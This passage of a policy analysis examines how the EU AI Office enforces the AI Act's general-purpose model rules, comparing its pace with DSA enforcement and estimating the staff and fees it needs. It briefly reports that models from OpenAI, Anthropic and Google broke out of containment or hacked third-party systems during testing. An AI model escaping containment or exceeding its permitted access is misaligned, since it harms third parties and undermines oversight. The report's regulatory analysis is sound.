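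The exemption covers only what happens before release, so much depends on whether the models were already on the EU market. A lab would find it hard to rely on the exemption if it was testing a model its customers could already use. Cornelißen reports that the Commission declined to say which versions of the models were available in the EU. If a lab had tested an unreleased version of a released model, the two sides would also have to argue about whether the versions were the same model.

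The Commission could also argue that a test that reaches a third party's computer is testing "in real world conditions", which the last sentence of Article 2(8) excludes from the exemption. This argument seems weaker than the one from Article 55. The Act defines such testing as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data, and an accidental escape fits that definition badly.

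The Commission's interpretation is most convincing for a model that the company later releases. Without it, a company could ignore every risk during development and have to explain itself only from the day of release, which would make the word "development" in Article 55 nearly meaningless. The interpretation is much less convincing for a model that is never released, since such a model may not count as a general-purpose model under the Act. This is uncomfortable because a company might well keep its most dangerous model for internal use.

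The labs could also argue that the events disclosed in July happened before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to fine them under these rules. But the duties already applied before then, and a lab whose safeguards were still inadequate in August would be in breach after the power began. Answers to the question about how the labs have changed their practices would help the Commission build a case on that later conduct.

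Even a clear win on the law might not give the Office a useful remedy, because restricting sales does little about a model that isn't on sale. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at the AI Accountability Lab, pointed out to Soares that a provider can also say it has fixed the problem or replaced the model. He thinks the Office should check whether signatories keep their commitments under the Code, such as reassessing risks after a serious incident. It could then ask for preventive measures, such as restricting a model's internet access until the provider solves the safety problem. That wouldn't resolve the dispute over the exemption, but OpenAI and Anthropic would find it awkward to argue against commitments they had signed.

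The dispute hasn't yet stopped the Office from gathering facts, since both labs have replied to its questions. It will matter when the Commission tries to order a measure or impose a fine.

### The pace compared with the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is a fair benchmark because the same department, DG CONNECT, enforces it against some of the same companies. The DSA's strictest rules began to apply to the first 19 very large platforms and search engines in late August 2023.

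| Step | DSA, very large platforms | AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Powers begin | 25 August 2023 | 2 August 2026 |
| First formal request for information | 12 October 2023, to X, after 48 days | 24 August 2026, to more than 30 companies, after 22 days |
| First formal proceeding | 18 December 2023, against X, after 115 days | None by 6 December 2026, after 126 days |
| First fine | 5 December 2025, €120 million for X | None |

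The AI Office sent its first requests in less than half the time the Commission took under the Digital Services Act, and sent them to many companies at once. It has now gone longer without opening a proceeding than the Commission did. If Bloomberg is right that the first will come in December or January, the Office will have taken a few weeks to at most about two months longer, which isn't much for a new regulator enforcing a disputed law.

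The comparison makes the Office look a little better than it should, because the Office had a year of meetings with the labs before its enforcement powers began, whereas the platforms' duties and the Commission's powers over them began together. By August the Office should have known which questions to ask first, and its quick start suggests that it did.

On the other hand, DSA cases are easier to start, because anyone can open X and check how it labels accounts or whether its advertising archive works. The 2025 fine concerned X's paid "verified" badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to public data, all of which outsiders could examine. The harder part of the case, on illegal content and disinformation, was still open when the Commission announced the fine. If the AI Office follows the same pattern, its first fine may well be for a missing training summary, and a decision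 on how a lab contains its models could take much longer.

The case against X took nearly two years to result in a fine. At that pace, a proceeding opened in January 2027 would end around December 2028.

The Commission can sometimes finish a case much sooner. In 2024 it opened a DSA case over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos. TikTok promised to withdraw the rewards programme, and the Commission made that promise binding 105 days after opening the case. The AI Act also allows binding commitments, and a lab might prefer them to a long argument about its internal tests.

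The two laws also increasingly apply to the same company. Uuk reports that the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the DSA. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank Interface recommends that the DSA team and the AI Office connect their risk assessments. The designation gives the Commission another way to question OpenAI about ChatGPT. It wouldn't help with an escape during testing, because the DSA doesn't regulate how a lab builds or trains a model.

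### Staff, law or politics?

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, predicted before the powers took effect that the first three to six months would set the tone for years. Four months in, opinions differ on how enforcement has gone.

Virkkunen defended the Office's record in Dublin on 14 October, saying "Our AI Office has started enforcing these rules" and that it had asked about security, external evaluation and monitoring. At another conference, she called the AI Act a strong basis for dealing with the problems AI agents pose and said the EU would keep enforcing it. In September, a Commission spokesperson told journalists that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards.

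Axel Voss, the German MEP who had counted the Office's staff in 2024, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. He belongs to Ursula von der Leyen's own party, though he had wanted a bigger Office for years. According to Uuk's summary, Voss mainly blamed the Commission's working methods, which he thinks are unsuited to such fast-changing technology.

In late September the New York Times concluded, from more than 20 interviews about governments and AI, that staffing and budget constraints had hampered enforcement of the Act. It also found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation and that the law was unclear on the Hugging Face breach. These problems have different remedies, so it helps to consider them separately.

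Staff shortages probably slow the Office's reading of companies' replies. Touzet told Soares in July that only about 35 people worked on enforcement. The enforcement staff now have to read and check copyright answers from dozens of companies and technical material from the most advanced labs. In an open letter to EU leaders, the think tank Pour Demain and other groups argued that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about things such as computing power and test results, and more specialists would clearly help with that.

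They wouldn't change the research exemption, or the fact that the incidents happened before August. The Commission was also still writing procedural rules in October. A draft lists six investigative steps that would each restart the time limit for fines, and would let companies see the case file only through outside advisers (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). The draft probably concerns the AI systems that the Office gained oversight of through the Omnibus, because similar rules for models had entered into force in August. If so, the Office's powers over chatbots began before the rules for using those powers were ready.

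Political caution is harder to prove. In July, after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under another digital law, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with severe consequences. The New York Times reported that von der Leyen and her commissioners hadn't decided whether to regulate AI more heavily, given the possible economic and geopolitical harm. Von der Leyen has also said she will bring the leading labs together to discuss how to pace the technology, and she may not want to fine them at the same time. No official has said publicly that any of this delayed a case. But Benifei, who believes the legal powers are sufficient, asked the Commission to give the Office political backing as well as resources and expertise, which suggests he thinks money alone wouldn't be enough.

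The Commission's next decision will be a better test of enforcement than the first four months. Uuk called information requests a necessary but insufficient first step, and the open letter calls on the Commission to follow them with evaluations, removal from the market and fines. Opening a proceeding against OpenAI or Anthropic requires a Commission decision and a modest amount of legal work. Most of the technical work comes afterwards, so a lack of evaluators will be a poor explanation if the Commission is still only requesting information by spring 2027.

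## How many staff would the job need?

Since the AI Act became law, published estimates have ranged from 53 people to more than 200, largely because they cover different jobs. The lowest is for the AI systems that the Omnibus placed under the Office, and the highest is for the whole of units A.2 and A.3. Several estimates come from a comparison with another team, which is a weak way to estimate how many people are needed to supervise an AI lab.

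### The published numbers

When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it asked for only five people for its own share of the work, such as preparing changes to the list of high-risk uses and staying in touch with national authorities. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, so the Commission had no reason to estimate how many staff it would need to supervise them.

In December 2024 Voss called for more than 200 staff in units A.2 and A.3 by the end of 2025, nearly seven times the 30 people he counted as working on the Act. He took the number from the Digital Services Act enforcement team, which Virkkunen had promised would reach 200 people by the same date. He argued that the Office needed expertise in every systemic risk, in the market and in the law, but he didn't calculate how many people each area would need.

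The open letter that Hinton and Acemoglu signed in June 2025 used the same comparison but called for fewer staff. It proposed 100 people in the AI Safety unit and 200 in the wider AI Office, according to CADE's *European Commission faces pressure as deadline nears for AI Code of Practice*. If the 200 includes the units that promote AI, the proposed supervisory team would be much smaller than the one Voss wanted.

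In July 2025, some of the experts who had drafted the Code's chapter on risk also called for a "dramatic increase" in the Office's staff and resources, according to MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025). The same experts suggested raising the computing threshold for systemic risk, which would leave the larger staff with fewer models to supervise.

The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph reports that Pour Demain thought the Office's projected staff and budget looked inadequate for the enforcement ahead, but does not report how it arrived at 160. Eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission for the same number in an open letter, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). Separately, the Office had hoped to employ 160 people across all its work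 by the end of 2025, a total that Transformer thought might be too small.

Pour Demain's target would require units A.2 and A.3 to grow by about 20 people a year, slightly less than their recent growth of roughly 24 a year. They had 71 people in August 2026 and would need 89 more by the end of 2030. But the Office would also have to replace people who leave, because contract agents can usually stay for only six years. The technologists who started in autumn 2024 will have to leave in autumn 2030 unless the Commission finds them another kind of post.

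The Commission's figure of 53 posts for the Omnibus covers different work: reading the documentation of AI systems, examining their source code, handling complaints and incidents, and imposing penalties. The Commission told member states that national authorities would together need 117 full-time staff to do the same job (European Commission, *AI Omnibus Q&A session*, 2025). That is only four or five people per country, so a single team could plausibly manage with fewer in total. However, the Commission was arguing for centralisation at the time, which gave it a reason to keep its own number low. Legislators then changed which systems the Office would supervise and postponed the high-risk rules, so the estimate no longer quite matches the job.

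| Who made the estimate | Staff | What it covers | By when | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | 5 | Policy work and contact with national authorities | Start of the AI Act | The tasks in the original proposal |
| Voss, December 2024 | More than 200 | Units A.2 and A.3 | End of 2025 | The DSA team's target |
| Open letter, June 2025 | 100, and 200 overall | AI Safety unit, and the wider AI Office | No date reported | The DSA team's size |
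| Commission, November 2025 | 53, of which 38 new | AI systems under the Omnibus | 2026 to 2027 | The new enforcement tasks |
| Pour Demain, by May 2026 | At least 160 | General-purpose AI supervision | 2030 | Not reported |

### The platform team as a yardstick

The Commission has to account for the DSA team's costs every year, so the team's size is easier to establish than the AI Office's. In 2025, about 138 full-time equivalents worked on the supervisory tasks that platforms pay for, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). Two-thirds were contract agents. The total is an average for a year in which 80 people joined, and it leaves out other DSA work, so it doesn't show whether the team reached the 200 people Virkkunen had promised.

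These staff supervised 24 very large platforms and search engines, or just under six people per service. In 2025 the Commission sent the companies that run them more than 80 requests for information, issued seven sets of preliminary findings and imposed its first fine. That is about one set of preliminary findings for every 20 full-time staff, though the staff also did a great deal of other work. At the same rate, 71 people would issue three or four sets a year.

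Outside help was a large part of the cost. The Commission spent €42.6 million on these tasks, about half of it on staff. Another €9.6 million went to expertise and other support, including €5 million for the EU's intellectual property agency and €1 million for the Joint Research Centre's algorithm specialists. The AI Office's testing tender is worth about €3 million a year. If the Office matched the DSA team's headcount, it would therefore have less outside support per person unless it also got more money for contractors.

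The two jobs also differ in ways that make a direct comparison unreliable. A platform's main services are public and change gradually, while a lab may replace its best model several times a year. But there are probably fewer frontier labs than very large platforms.

### Would a fee on AI companies help?

Platforms pay for their own supervision under the DSA. The Commission estimates its costs for the coming year and divides them among the companies, charging each at most 0.05% of its worldwide net income. The fees levied in 2025 came to €54.8 million, and every company paid on time. The money is reserved for DSA supervision, so the team doesn't have to compete for it with the rest of DG CONNECT.

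The Commission didn't propose such a fee for AI model providers in the Omnibus, and the final law lets the Office recover costs only from companies that break the rules on AI systems. In July 2025 Virkkunen said a fee like the DSA's remained possible under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large technology companies, but that there was no current proposal, according to PYMNTS's *European Commission Has No Plans for Digital Markets Act Supervisory Fee*.

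The chief executive of Mistral has proposed that AI companies pay a levy of 1 to 1.5% of their revenue from AI models in Europe, but the money would go to the cultural industries, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Mistral's CEO Proposes a European Revenue Levy on AI to Compensate Creators*.

A supervisory fee would be small for the companies. The DSA team cost about €153,000 per full-time employee in 2025, plus roughly the same amount again for contractors, computing and other expenses. At those rates, a team of 160 would cost about €49 million a year. If ten labs split the bill equally, each would pay just under €5 million, less than a thousandth of the maximum fine Christoph calculates for Alphabet.

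Legislators would need to change the DSA's fee formula for AI companies. It limits the fee based on net income, so a company making a loss pays nothing, and a leading AI lab can spend so much on computing that it has no profit. A fee based on revenue or on the number of advanced models would avoid this, but either would probably be challenged in court. Companies including Google, Meta, TikTok and Amazon had eleven cases pending over their DSA fees in March 2026.

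The DSA fee hasn't solved the Commission's hiring problem. In 2025 the Commission spent €8.1 million (28%) less on DSA staff than it had forecast, even though the money was available. It attributes the lower staffing to recruits arriving later than planned. A fee would give the AI Office something close to its own budget and let it commit to posts earlier, which would help applicants who now have to wait for the EU budget. But it would not shorten the selection procedure or change the pay scale for contract agents.

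### How many people per lab?

The calculation below is original to this report. It starts with the roughly 36 to 40 people in the AI Safety unit. The share who are managers and support staff isn't public, so the calculation assumes 10% to 25%. It also uses the June 2025 letter's estimate that most of the Code's obligations would apply to between five and fifteen companies.

| Assumptions | Staff | After management and support | Providers | People per provider |
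|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 40 | 36 | 5 | 7.2 |
| Middle | 40 | 32 | 10 | 3.2 |
| Unfavourable | 36 | 27 | 15 | 1.8 |
| Middle, plus half of unit A.2 | 55 | 44 | 10 | 4.4 |
| Pour Demain's target | 160 | 128 | 10 | 12.8 |

The number of staff available per provider depends more on how many providers there are than on the unit's exact headcount. Going from ten providers to fifteen cuts the staff for each by a third, while the dispute over whether the unit has 36 or 40 staff changes the figure by only a tenth.

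About three people per lab is too few for a complete team. The Office's testing tender covers five fields of risk, and few people are expert in more than one or two of them. The unit therefore has to share its specialists across labs, so a biologist would work on every lab's models. This is efficient except when two labs' models require the biologist's attention in the same week.

The AI Office compares better with the DSA team than Voss's argument implies. Before subtracting managers, the AI Safety unit and half of unit A.2 have 5.5 people for each of ten labs, almost the same as the DSA team's 5.75 per service. But some companies own several services. Google has at least five and Meta has two, so the 24 services belong to at most 19 companies, and the DSA team has at least seven people per company. The AI Office has fewer people per company, but it would need about 73 people working on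 models to match the DSA team, not 200.

The Office looks much more thinly staffed when we count models instead of companies. If each of the ten labs releases three advanced models a year, the Office has fewer than two people per new model. The fairer count depends on how much work staff can reuse. A lab's safety framework and security arrangements mostly carry over from one model to the next, but each model needs new test results.

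### The case for a small office

Some of the Office's critics may be asking for more staff than its legal duties require. The AI Act makes the labs test their own models, assess the risks and document the results. The Office checks this work, and checking a test usually takes much less time than designing and running it. If a lab submits weak evidence, the lab has to improve it.

The Code reduces the work further. The European Commission said its enforcement for companies that signed the Code would focus on whether they follow it. The June 2025 letter, which asked for more staff, also said most of the Code's obligations overlap with what the industry already does. If that is right, the Office is mostly checking that companies keep up existing practices.

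The Office can also choose its cases. It does not have to open proceedings against five labs at once, and one well-prepared case may persuade the other labs to change their behaviour. Member states' governments wanted it to have similar freedom over AI systems. Agence Europe reported during the negotiations on the Omnibus that a first compromise text would have required the Office to open proceedings when it had a reasonable suspicion, but a second only allowed it to investigate.

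The number of staff needed also depends on their skill. Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, says in Bloomberg Law's *EU AI Act Enforcement Hampered By Lack of Funding, Expertise* that enforcers need "some real experts" to understand what companies tell them. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher who used to work at Google DeepMind, also told Transformer that rules on matters such as computing thresholds require people who know how companies train and deploy models. Ten junior evaluators might all miss a flaw in a lab's tests that one experienced researcher would notice in an afternoon. Hiring quickly could make the Office less effective for a while, since its few experienced people would have to train the newcomers.

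The routine workload supports this view. Suppose ten labs send a total of 30 new Model Reports a year, and a specialist in each of the five fields spends a week on every report. That would take 150 weeks of work, or around a tenth of the roughly 1,400 weeks that the 32 people in the middle estimate work in a year. Even if the Office ran its own tests on all 30 models, which is far more than the law requires, four weeks' work per model in each field would take a little over two-fifths of their time.

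A unit of about 40 good people can probably keep up with the labs' reports in an ordinary month, but it would struggle in a month like September 2026.

### Work that can't wait

Lab accidents can happen when the Office is already busy, and it can't postpone them as it can a case. Between late July and mid-September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all disclosed break-ins by their models while the Office was sending its first formal requests.

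New models are nearly as urgent. They must comply with the rules from the day of their release, as artificialintelligenceact.eu explains, but the Office often gets the Model Report only around that day. If a safeguard doesn't work, people can misuse the model before anyone at the Office has read the report, so a few days' delay matters much more here than in a dispute over a copyright policy.

Putting the burden of proof on labs also helps the Office less in an emergency. A lab has to explain what went wrong, but it may not know yet, and it has an interest in describing the incident as minor. OpenAI never filed the report it owed on the RubyGems incident. The Office's staff have to notice what is missing, which takes more independent work than checking a complete file.

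All three disclosures in summer 2026 involved hacking or containment, so they needed the same specialists. The Office was fairly lucky, because cybersecurity is the technical background that Virkkunen singled out among the AI Safety unit's staff. Three biological incidents in two months might have been much harder to handle. Skill matters a great deal, as Zenner argued, but the Office would also have needed enough virologists to work on several incidents at once.

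It is therefore better to estimate the Office's needs from the number of urgent jobs it should be able to handle at once in each field. Such an estimate could allow three specialists for each job and two more people in each field to cover holidays and departures. It could then add eight engineers to run and protect the testing systems, a lawyer and a case manager for each of ten labs, and enough managers and support staff to make up a fifth of the total. These figures are assumptions, but they give a sense of scale.

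| Urgent jobs at once in each field | Specialists | Engineers, lawyers and case managers | Total with management and support |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 25 | 28 | About 66 |
| Two | 40 | 28 | 85 |
| Three | 55 | 28 | About 104 |

The Office had perhaps 55 people working on models in August 2026, counting half of unit A.2. That is somewhat fewer than it would need for one urgent job in each field, and 30 fewer than it would need for two. The estimate of need is probably a little high for the simplest case, because a specialist in loss of control can often help with a hacking incident. It could be too low if the Office wants to investigate the labs on its own initiative while it deals with emergencies.

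By this reckoning, 85 to 105 people working only on models would be reasonable for handling emergencies. Pour Demain's 160 makes more sense for an Office that also tests models regularly and checks every provider without waiting for a complaint. AI Founders expects the present team to act mainly on complaints and thinks systematic enforcement would become realistic at about half of Pour Demain's figure. Voss's 200 is harder to justify for models alone, but he was counting all of unit A.2, including the people who answer companies' questions and work on technical standards.

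The roughly 40 posts planned for 2027 would more than close the gap of 30 if the new staff worked on models. But the Commission justified most of those posts by the extra work on AI systems, and many are for lawyers, operations specialists and paralegals. By the calculation above, the largest shortage is of technical specialists. The Office would need 48 specialists and engineers to handle two urgent jobs in each field, and the AI Safety unit has about 32 people, excluding managers and support staff. Contractors can fill some of that gap for planned tests, but they are less useful at the start of an incident, when the Office may not yet know which contractor it needs or whether it can share the lab's confidential information outside the Office.
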